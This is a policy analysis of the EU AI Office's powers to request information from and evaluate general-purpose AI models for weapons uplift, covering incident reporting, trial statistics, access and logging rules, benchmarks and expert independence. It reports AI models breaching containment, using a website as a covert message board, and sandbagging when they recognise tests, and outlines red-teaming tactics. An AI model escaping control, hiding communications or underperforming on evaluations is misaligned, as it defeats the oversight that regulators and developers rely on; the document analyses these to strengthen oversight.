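The Commission seems to have a stronger legal basis for asking questions than for imposing fines over the break-ins themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, and the Commission may ask how they secure those, whatever the status of the model that escaped. It may also need answers to establish whether the tested model was on the market or going to be. To fine either company for the break-in, it would have to persuade a court that the duty applied during the test.

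This dispute matters for a weapons ban because developers usually discover dangerous abilities in testing. If Scannell is right, a company would not have to give the Office any information about such a discovery while the model stayed in research. Under the Commission's lifecycle reading, the Office could ask about it immediately.

### Incident reports, complaints and whistleblowers

The Office needs some idea of what to ask before it can send a useful request, and part of that comes from the provider's own incident reports. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Some US states have since followed. California now gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while the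 AI Act requires a report "without undue delay".

To make reporting easier, the Commission published a template for providers of models with systemic risk and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

The reporting threshold remains a problem. The Act's list of harms, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), includes deaths, disrupted infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, doubt that the Hugging Face break-in led to any of these. Cybersecurity breaches count only under the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Herbosch concludes that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that developers might not have to report future ones.

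In practice, the provider first decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, but not the RubyGems incident or another in which its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. The scientific panel warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report.

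Companies that build products on someone else's model, which the Act calls downstream providers, can lodge a complaint against the model's provider. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and then wants to drop them, it must first let the complainant comment. A downstream provider might notice that an update has weakened a model's refusals. But it depends on the model's provider for its product, and few companies would have reason to test whether a model helps with nerve agents.

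The Office has also opened a complaint tool for users and a confidential whistleblower tool for industry workers. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

For a weapons ban, the whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable of these channels. An employee may know that the company stopped a test early or left the worst result out of what it sent to the AI Office, which requests for information won't reliably reveal. The tool's value depends heavily on whether people at American or Chinese laboratories trust a European authority to protect them. EU law can do little for someone who loses a job in San Francisco, and less for someone who faces prosecution at home for disclosing state secrets.

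### What documents can prove about uplift

Documents are much better evidence that a provider has broken a ban than that it has respected one. If an internal memo showed that untrained people had completed most steps of a dangerous procedure with the model's help, and the company had released the model anyway, a government would hardly need further evidence. A memo reporting no such help would be much weaker evidence of compliance, because the result depends on how hard the company tried to get help from the model.

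The size of the trial matters too. In a hypothetical trial, 40 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. Of the 20 who have only the internet, 8 succeed, and of the 20 who also have the model, 9 succeed. The company truthfully reports a difference of five percentage points, which is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −26 to +36 points, so the data are compatible with a model that nearly doubles the success rate. An examiner who saw only the summary could easily find this result reassuring.

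The Office can check such a summary by demanding the test protocol, the raw results and the transcripts. An expert could then see whether the testers had switched off the model's refusals and given it the tools a real attacker would use, and whether its answers were any good. The Office can also ask several developers the same questions to see whether one of them uses tests that are noticeably easier to pass. Documents written before the request deserve more weight than answers the company's lawyers drafted afterwards.

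Records of how people use a model could be more revealing than tests, because they show its responses to real users. The procedural rules provide for real-time or near real-time sharing of information, so in principle the Office could watch for changes in how often a model's filters catch questions about weapons. These records miss requests that the provider's monitoring fails to recognise. The provider may have no records for an open model that people run on their own computers.

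It is also hard to verify a provider's promises from documents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that providers can claim to have fixed a problem, or to have shut down one model and moved to another. The Office can use documents to check that a company adopted a new safeguard, but someone has to attack the safeguard to find out whether it works.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute calls the requests a necessary first step that is not enough to enforce the Act. The Act also lets the Office examine a model itself when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*.

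## How the Office evaluates a model

The Office can request information to learn what a provider tested and recorded, but it has to test a model to find out what the model can do. The European Commission's *Article 92* (official text as of late July 2026) allows such testing. The detailed rules are in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

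In most cases, the Office will probably never use its formal powers. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues", its informal talks with providers, as its first tool of choice, and says it may use its formal powers where these talks are not sufficient.

### Grounds for an evaluation

The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, without having to show that the information was insufficient.

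The Office will mostly need the systemic-risk ground to test models for weapons assistance. Providers of less advanced models have duties on documentation and copyright, and a test of biological knowledge would give little evidence of whether they had met them. For the most advanced models, the Office could use either ground, because their providers have duties under Article 55.

A qualified alert from the scientific panel can prompt the Office to evaluate a model. Under Article 90, the panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, not proof. The Commission can investigate a systemic risk without an alert, and an alert does not oblige it to test the model. But the Office would find it harder to defend inaction after most of the panel had submitted a reasoned suspicion.

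The European Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, and they first met in person on 23 November, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk and CBRN risks, among other subjects. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert. Since 9 October, the panel has contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, so at least part of that questioning came after the August letters. The questions covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

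### Before the Commission asks for access

The Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March. Waiting for a meeting could delay an urgent case by more than three months, so the Office will presumably consult the Board in writing.

The Office may also invite the provider to a structured dialogue about its internal tests, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This gives the provider a chance to hand over whatever was missing and avoid an evaluation. It also helps the Office work out what to ask for, e.g. an internal version of the model without safeguards, if the company keeps one. An invitation restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, so a provider gains little by dragging out the talks.

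The drawback is that the provider gets a warning and could spend the weeks of dialogue strengthening its filters against the attacks it expects. That would be good for public safety, but the Office would then be testing a safer product than the one people had been using, and its result would be weak evidence of past compliance with a ban.

### What the Commission can demand

If the Office still wants to test the model, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access. The decision must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing. Article 2 of the Commission's implementing regulation also requires the decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access.

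The Commission can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. These standards matter because a thorough evaluation can require a great many answers. If a provider let testers collect only ten answers a minute, collecting 200,000 would take about two weeks without a break.

The regulation lists several forms of access, which would let testers do quite different things:

- An application programming interface (API) lets the testers' software send questions to the model. On its own it may show them no more than a paying customer sees, and they may not be able to tell whether a model lacked the answer or a filter blocked it.
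- Internal access could let them use versions and tools that the provider reserves for its staff.
- The source code shows how the provider trains and runs the model. It reveals little about what the model knows.
- The weights, i.e. the model's parameters, hold that knowledge. Testers who have them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing, as a thief could.
- Access to the hosting infrastructure helps testers check which version is running and what filters surround it.
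- Inspecting and modifying the system state lets them examine the model's internal workings during a conversation and change them.

Evaluators may be given all the access the provider's employees have, or more, but the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. For example, a company that suspends accounts for repeated questions about toxins would presumably have to exempt the testers.

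A provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but a challenge does not automatically suspend it.

### Switching off the provider's logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the testers' questions might train the model to handle exactly those questions. It might also recognise their account and give it a more cautious version of the model.

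If the model runs on the provider's own servers, however, the testers cannot easily confirm that the logging is off. They could instead run the model on computers that the Commission controls, but this takes a lot of hardware, and the Commission would then hold a copy of the weights, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

Turning off the provider's logs also removes evidence that could support a certification. Normally the logs could help confirm what the testers did if someone later accused them of testing carelessly or misreporting a result. Without the logs, the testers' own records may be the only evidence, so the Commission would need to keep those records in a form that others could check.

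### From the draft to the final rules

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes its main passages, which differ from the final text in several places:

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of an access decision | Technical means, components and conditions | Also tools, a time limit and, if needed, minimum technical standards |
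| Access at employee level | One of the listed forms of access | Listed, but expressly not the upper limit |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to disable it |
| Real-time sharing of information | Commission defines the methods and duration | Commission may first invite the provider to propose other methods |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |

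CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies, wanted much narrower powers. In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), it called the access rights unlimited and clearly disproportionate. It argued that the Commission should request access to a model only as a last resort, and then preferably through an API, because other forms of access could expose trade secrets. It considered employee-level access a dangerous precedent.

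The wording of Article 92 only partly supports CCIA Europe. The Office can test a model for compliance only after documents have proved insufficient, but that condition does not apply to an investigation of systemic risk. Article 92 also allows access through APIs "or" other appropriate means, without ranking them. Article 78 supports CCIA Europe more strongly, because it allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work.

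CCIA Europe's objection to the power to have logging disabled is harder to dismiss. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to protect them against theft, and access logs are a basic way to detect it. CCIA Europe added that disabling the logs could breach other laws, such as those on data protection, and suggested controlled testing environments that would keep the logs while protecting confidentiality. This seems a sensible compromise, and the final text leaves room for it because the Commission may have logging disabled only as far as necessary.

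Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported both powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. He argued that tests through an API alone cannot identify some systemic risks, and that providers who could monitor the Commission's tests might adapt their models' behaviour. He also wanted the rules to go further:

- The Commission should have access to versions of a model both with and without its safeguards.
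- The length of an evaluation should match the complexity and risk of the model.
- The Commission should publish a summary of its findings, with trade secrets removed.

The final regulation grants none of these explicitly. The Commission could still probably obtain a version of the model without safeguards if the provider's employees have one, and it can decide how long to test. But no provision requires it to publish its findings, which is the omission that would matter most to a foreign government looking for evidence of compliance.

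An objection from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, may have made the rules stricter. The association complained that employee-level access was an inconsistent standard because it depended on the provider, and it wanted access limited to what was necessary and proportionate. The final text does tie access to the objectives of the evaluation, but it no longer caps access at employee level, so a company cannot keep the Commission out of part of its model by keeping its own staff out too.

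### A claim of no biological uplift

Suppose a provider tells the Office that its model gives no meaningful biological uplift. As evidence, the provider supplies a score of 40% on 100 biology questions, a sentence saying that outside experts found no serious concern, and a trial that found no significant difference between people with the model and people without it. The Office asks for the transcripts, and the provider sends the same figures in a longer document.

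Even the 40% may depend on how the provider counted refusals, which the summary doesn't include. A model that answers 40 questions correctly, refuses 25 and gets 35 wrong would score 40% if refusals count as failures, 53% if the provider leaves them out, and 65% if they count as successes.

According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), OpenAI made the last of these choices for its GPT-6 Astra model, assuming that the model could have answered when it refused. This is the cautious option because it can overstate the model's ability but not understate it. Martino Lena finds the choice defensible but objects that nothing in OpenAI's report distinguishes it from a purely technical one.

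She proposes that the Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which providers make such judgements. Each provider would have to say where its decisions fall in the taxonomy and explain them, so the Office could compare companies and spot outliers. With the hypothetical summary, the Office would know straight away how the provider had treated refusals.

The Office now has grounds for an evaluation because the documents are insufficient to judge compliance. It should ask for at least two versions of the model, the one on sale and one that doesn't refuse requests and has no filters. If the second version performs poorly despite a serious effort to draw out its abilities, the provider's claim looks strong because the claim doesn't depend on the safeguards. If the second version performs well, only the safeguards prevent users from getting real help, so the Office has to test how easily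 people can get around them.

The Office would also want to give the model the tools a determined user would give it, such as web search and scientific software, and to ask the provider's staff how they obtained their own results.

### Question sets

A question set is the easiest test to run. The Office can put the same questions to every provider's model and repeat them after each update. A high score shows that a model can provide information relevant to a weapon, but not that it could guide an amateur through weeks of laboratory work. A low score is reassuring only if the questions were relevant, the model performed to its full ability, and the testers had disabled its refusals.

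Testers can also use question sets to check the safeguards. Suppose they send the version on sale 300 dangerous requests and it gives no usable help. At the usual 95% confidence, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1% (roughly 3 divided by 300). If the rate really were 1%, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with this probability:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the testers are as inventive as the attacker. A persistent user could therefore still have a substantial chance of getting help from a model that refused all 300 test requests.

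### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model. They can rephrase requests, split a problem into innocent-looking parts and follow up on vague answers. They can also recognise a plausible answer that would fail in practice.

As with documents, the Office can prove a violation this way more easily than it can prove compliance. If the specialists succeed even once, they have shown that the model can give prohibited help, at least to someone with their skills. If they fail, the model may be safe, or the team may have been too small, had too little time or lacked the right background. The provider's sentence about outside experts who found no serious concern is therefore almost no evidence of compliance until the Office knows who they were, what access they had and how long they spent.

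### Controlled uplift studies

A controlled uplift study, in which volunteers attempt a harmless substitute task with or without the model, comes closest to measuring what a ban would prohibit. As the hypothetical trial with 40 volunteers showed, a small study can miss a large effect. For a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

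n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the success rate without the model, and p₂ is the rate with it. If 40% of people succeed without the model, the study needs about 95 people per group to detect a rise to 60%. To detect a rise to 50%, it needs about 385 per group, or 770 in total.

A large study with a narrow range of uncertainty would best support the provider's claim, but its result would apply only to people with similar training, working on that task for that long. A harmless substitute may also leave out the step where real attackers get stuck. Without a legal limit on uplift, the Office could report the size of the effect but would have to defend its own judgement that the effect was small enough.

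### How far public benchmarks cover the Code's risks

The Office could save work by relying on public benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well these benchmarks match the risks in the Code of Practice. They sorted 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the Code's lists of 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (what it tends to do).

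Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, sorted the questions, and human experts labelled a sample of 597 to check the results. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

Most of the questions concerned a model's tendency to state falsehoods, its social biases and its reliability. Only 17 tested CBRN capabilities and 31 tested offensive cyber capabilities, together about one question in 4,000. None tested evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, three capabilities linked to loss of control.

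Prandi and colleagues also give figures for each risk as a whole, which look better. By their count, 1.7% of questions bear on CBRN risk and 0.8% on cyber offence. But the 1.7% includes questions on broader traits, such as a tendency to suggest illegal acts. Only 17 of the 3,396 questions counted towards CBRN risk test CBRN capabilities directly.

The counts are less reliable than the overall agreement suggests. With 17 CBRN questions among almost 195,000, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the human check can't show how well Gemini recognises them. MMLU, the largest benchmark in the study, has sections on virology and computer security, and a judge with a broader definition of relevance might have counted many more questions. However, a few hundred more virology exam questions would do little to measure uplift.

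The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues say that OpenAI and Anthropic use a set of biology tests from the organisation SecureBio, but they did not include it among the six benchmarks they analysed. They also acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential tests. Their study therefore supports distrusting a provider that cites only general-purpose benchmarks, which are almost useless as evidence on weapons, but it does not show that nobody tests for weapons risks.

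Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators combine benchmarks with other evidence, such as red-teaming and monitoring of models in use. They warn that benchmark questions can leak into training data, so a model may just remember the answers. In a weapons test, leaked questions would tend to make a model look more dangerous than it is. But a provider could also use them to train the model to refuse those particular questions, which is an argument for the Office to keep its own questions secret.

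### Models that recognise a test

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the ability to give the right one, or because it is deliberately performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Even an honest provider's model could sandbag, since it could pick up the behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

Outside testers have had trouble ruling out sandbagging. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and cautioned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", as Uuk reports. METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. It could not have been confident of noticing if o3 had sandbagged, though this does not mean that o3 did.

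A model can only treat a test differently from real use if it can detect the test, and tests are often easy to detect. A list of neatly worded questions about pathogens, for example, lacks the typing errors, changes of mind and half-finished work that real users' messages contain. The Office could make its tests more realistic by basing them on records of real use.

With the weights, the Office could also retrain the model briefly on a few correct answers. If its score on other questions then rose sharply, the model had probably learned much of the material before the retraining. Testers who have only an API cannot run this check, which is one of the better arguments for the broad access that CCIA Europe opposed.

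Testers can also check the reasoning that a model writes before it answers for any mention that it is being tested. This method seems to be getting weaker. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor and less reliable but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment, meaning its disposition to behave as intended. The Commission has asked for information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary of an article in the news outlet Rapporteur.

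Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, mainly undermines reassuring results. A working answer to an expert's question shows that the model can help, whether or not it detected the test. If the model fails to give one, the Office has to consider whether it would also fail for a real attacker.

### When a result expires

An evaluation covers the version the Office tested. A month later, the provider may retrain the model, loosen a filter after complaints from biology students, or connect the model to new tools. Any of these changes could affect how much help it gives with weapons. Large uplift studies are especially likely to be out of date, because they take so long to organise that the provider may have replaced the model before the results are ready.

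The European Commission's rules partly allow for this, since the Commission can reopen a closed case after a significant change in a model's systemic risks. But the rules set no expiry date for a finding and do not require a new evaluation after an update. They also leave open whether an access decision for one version covers the next. The Commission could avoid a dispute over this by naming later versions in the decision.

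For others to rely on a finding, it would at least have to identify the exact version of the model tested. The Office could record a cryptographic hash of the weights, which is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters a single number. An inspector with access to the provider's servers could later use the hash to check whether the company was still running the tested model. The hash would not reveal changes to filters or tools, so the Office would have to record these separately.

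A result can also go out of date even if the provider doesn't change the model. Users find new ways around safeguards, and other companies build software that makes an existing model more capable. An August finding that a model gave no serious help might be wrong by the following spring.

### No announced evaluation by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92, though it has no duty to announce one and could have started one quietly. According to Uuk, The Future Society and other civil society groups urged EU leaders in a November open letter to follow the information requests with further steps, starting with evaluations. They also called for the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results.

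The Office is still preparing to evaluate models. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. On 27 November, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations". In these, outside evaluators work within a provider over an extended period, with access similar to employees'. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena.

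The workshop will cover how long embedded evaluators should stay, what they should be able to see, and when a provider may redact or delay their reports. These questions overlap with Uuk's requests on the length of evaluations and the publication of results. But the invitation does not link embedded evaluations to Article 92, so the workshop may shape the tests that providers commission from external evaluators rather than those the Commission runs itself.

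## Who carries out the tests, and where weapons expertise comes from

To evaluate a model for weapons risks, the Office needs people who can run the tests and people who can tell whether the model's answers would work in practice. It has a small technical team of its own and seems to buy most of its expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from contractors.

### Staff and budget

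In July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Other counts of the safety team are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 for the evaluation unit in the same week. Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, according to Agence Europe. In late September, the New York Times reported about 40 (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The team doesn't seem to have grown much since enforcement began.

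If the Office divided 38 people evenly among ten providers, each provider would get fewer than four. Those staff would have to read the provider's documents, follow its new releases and prepare evaluations on every risk in the Code. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This makes sense for a ban on weapons assistance, because those models are the most likely to give serious help, but it would leave older and specialised models largely unexamined.

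The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. They are for "new enforcement tasks", which may include supervising the AI systems that the July amendments added to the Office's workload, so some of the new staff might never test a model.

The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, Christoph reports. It thought the staffing and budget then projected looked inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. The figure covers only model supervision, so it should be compared with the 72 people in the safety and compliance teams rather than the Office's total of 145. Even if all 38 new posts went to those two teams, they would have 110 people.

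The Office has also been short of money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put its 2025 budget at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that the UK's national institute started with. At least two of the Office's staff had moved to that institute during the year.

Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen. Her answer, as Agence Europe quotes it, mentions no biologists or chemists. The Office can probably judge for itself whether a model has found a real software flaw, but it would need help to judge a protocol for growing a virus.

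### How the Commission appoints independent experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 4 of the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 allows it to find them in several ways:

- It can publish a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria. It may keep a standing list of suitable applicants and later choose from that list without a further selection.
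- It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel.
- It can hire experts under the EU's public procurement rules.

An open call is the most transparent of these options but probably too slow for an urgent case. The Commission could appoint someone from a standing list or the panel within days if it had already recruited people with the right background.

The experts must be independent of AI providers. The Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with the provider under evaluation, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It also considers earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission, though the regulation doesn't specify whether these count for or against the expert. Each expert must declare any interest that could compromise their independence, including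 relevant circumstances of close family members.

The Commission only has to take past ties into account, so a recent contract with a provider does not automatically disqualify an expert. Uuk criticised the draft for this and compared it with the rules at two other EU bodies that assess risks to the public:

| Who | Past ties to industry | Declarations of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts evaluating AI models | Commission considers at least the previous 12 months | Required, but Article 3 does not require publication |
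| Members of the AI scientific panel | No set period | Published |
| Experts at the European Medicines Agency | Restrictions on industry employment in the previous three years | Published |
| Experts at the European Food Safety Authority | Experts declare interests from the previous five years | Published |

Uuk suggested adapting the medicines agency's rules, because he accepted that few people can evaluate advanced models and that experience at a provider can be an asset. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from industry if they cut their current ties. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude them. He also wanted to bar experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an evaluation, so that nobody would write a favourable report in the hope of a job.

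The final regulation requires experts to declare their interests, which the draft did not, but it does not ban them from joining a provider afterwards. For certification, the missing ban seems a more serious gap than the short look-back period, because a government deciding whether to trust the result can check an expert's past but not which job offers the expert is hoping for.

A provider may send the Commission reasoned observations on the experts chosen to test its model. The Commission can end an expert's appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. It can also end the appointment if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The high standard of proof makes it hard for a provider to stall an evaluation by objecting to one expert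 after another. A foreign government that distrusted an expert would have no equivalent right to comment.

### Who sits on the scientific panel

The European Commission (2025) announced 60 seats on the panel in its call for applicants. This is the maximum allowed under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025), which governs the panel. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

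Each of the 27 member states, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three nationals on the panel if enough suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries, so no more than 12 can come from elsewhere, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The national minimums can take up half the seats, though the Commission may depart from them if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise.

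The selection criteria cover expertise in AI, its effects and the sectors that use it, but do not reserve a seat for a weapons specialist. The Commission can draw on a reserve list of qualified applicants only to replace members who leave.

During their term, panel members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. There is no rule on earlier jobs, but if the Commission appoints a member to evaluate a model, the 12-month look-back applies as it does to any other independent expert. The Commission must also check whether the new role conflicts with the member's current work for the panel and, if it does, reassign the panel work.

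The Commission pays panel members only for tasks that the Office has requested and appointed them to as rapporteur or contributor. Members receive no fee for preparing a qualified alert about a model on their own initiative. A member who wants the Commission to demand information from a provider must be the rapporteur for a task and have the support of a third of the panel. These rules make it harder for a biologist acting alone on a suspicion to start an investigation than for the Office to ask the panel's opinion.

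### External evaluators hired by providers

The Code of Practice also gives external evaluators a role. Within the Code's requirements, the provider normally chooses these evaluators, pays them and decides what they may see. Their reports can help the Office judge compliance, but they are not Commission evaluations.

The same organisation could test models for providers and for the Office at different times. In its call for a workshop on external evaluators, the European Commission stated that the requirements under discussion would not cover scientific panel members or the independent experts it appoints. An organisation that qualifies to test a model for its provider would therefore have to pass separate Commission checks before testing one for the Office, and its earlier contract would count as a tie to the provider.

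At the workshop on 15 July 2026, the Office presented a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office wants evaluators to know the field they test, have the necessary evaluation skills and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but asked for clearer criteria, including for scoring financial and managerial independence. The Office published its response in October and said its view may change.

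Financial independence is hard to score because the provider usually pays for the test. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one company has a reason to avoid upsetting it. One that earns 10% from each of six companies could lose any one of them more easily, but it still depends on the industry for 60% of its income. A fund that collected money from all providers and assigned evaluators to them would give evaluators less reason to please either a single company or the industry, though the Office has not announced such a plan.

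Publishing the Office's scores for evaluators would help outsiders decide how much weight to give a provider's safety report. Scoring evaluators would be closer to accrediting a laboratory than to certifying a model. A high score would mean that the evaluator was competent and independent, but the evaluator might still have had only three days to test a heavily filtered version of the model.

### Embedded evaluation and its limits on publication

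Embedded evaluators, who work inside a provider much as its employees do, could avoid this problem of limited access. For the January 2027 workshop, the European Commission lists things they might see, including training data, internal deployment logs, monitoring systems, incident records and advance notice of new training methods.

Such access could reveal much that a short test misses. An embedded biologist could learn that researchers had stopped testing an internal model after it solved a difficult laboratory problem, or notice that the company had tested a weaker version than the one its staff used. The biologist could also see a model before release, the stage at which many of the legal doubts about the Office's powers arise. However, evaluators may grow close to the people they work beside, and the Office has raised cooling-off periods and regular rotation as possible safeguards.

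It has also asked whether embedded evaluators should have public qualification tiers and whether a regulator such as the Office should grade them. Grading could be difficult because confidentiality agreements may cover evaluators' best work. An expert who has spent years on secret weapons assessments might look less qualified on paper than one who has published a few benchmarks.

The greater difficulty for certification is that evaluators may be unable to publish their evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because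 it thought publication could help other developers speed up too.

Readers can still learn METR's conclusion, but they must trust its judgement for much of the reasoning. That may be enough for people who know METR's work, but a rival state would have more reason to suspect that the redactions hid something important or that METR had misread the data.

Redactions in a report on weapons uplift would probably be even heavier, and more justified. The most convincing evidence that a model can help with a nerve agent is the text of its answer, which nobody should publish. The Office has suggested that reports could indicate what the provider removed and whether the removals affect the conclusions. Readers could then at least tell whether a report left out dangerous instructions or a success rate. An evaluator could, for instance, withhold the task but publish the number of participants, their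 training, the time they had and how many succeeded.

### Who won the weapons-risk contract

In May 2025, the Commission opened a €9 million tender for help assessing systemic risks, as reported in MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). It had six parts, called lots: CBRN risks, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, sociotechnical risks, and software for testing AI agents. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post encouraging safety organisations to apply, listed budgets of €1.8 million for the CBRN lot and €2 million for the cyber offence lot.

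FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI. The three subcontractors are GovAI for models of how an attack might happen, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threats, and Equistamp for building the tests. FAR.AI did not disclose the sum awarded. The contract for sociotechnical risks went to the consultancy Technopolis Group, which had earlier helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice.

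The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires contractors to hold workshops with the Office on each of the five risks to work out how harm could occur, write risk scenarios and propose thresholds. They must then build new tests that only the Commission can use, adapt existing public ones, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. The Commission can also order red-teaming and uplift studies when it needs them.

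The thresholds may be the most useful part for a weapons ban, since EU law sets no limit on uplift. If the consortium defined an unacceptable level of help, the Office could apply it to every model it tested. The threshold would not bind providers, but a provider whose model exceeded it would struggle to defend its own, laxer limit as appropriate.

The budget looks small for this work. Spread over three years and six organisations, €1.8 million comes to €100,000 a year each, enough for perhaps one specialist. An uplift study large enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 40% to 50% needs about 770 people. If each cost €1,500 in pay, supervision and laboratory space (a hypothetical figure), then:

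770 × €1,500 ≈ €1.16 million

This would use almost two-thirds of the CBRN budget on one study of one model version. The Office could more easily afford question sets and expert red-teaming, but these are weaker evidence of how much a model helps an amateur.

SecureBio (2026) plans to supply existing biological tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and develop new ones for scenarios they miss. It will also compare models' scores with those of human experts. This helps because a score of 40% means little unless one knows what a trained virologist would score.

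According to Prandi and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic use SecureBio's biology tests. If either company paid for them recently, the Commission would have to consider this before appointing SecureBio's staff to evaluate that company's model. The companies also already know the existing tests, so private tests will probably have to provide most of the independent evidence.

The Commission's contract is SecureBio's second large government contract, after an award from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Shared tests would make it easier to compare European and American results. But a flaw in SecureBio's method could mislead both governments, so their agreement that a model was safe would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

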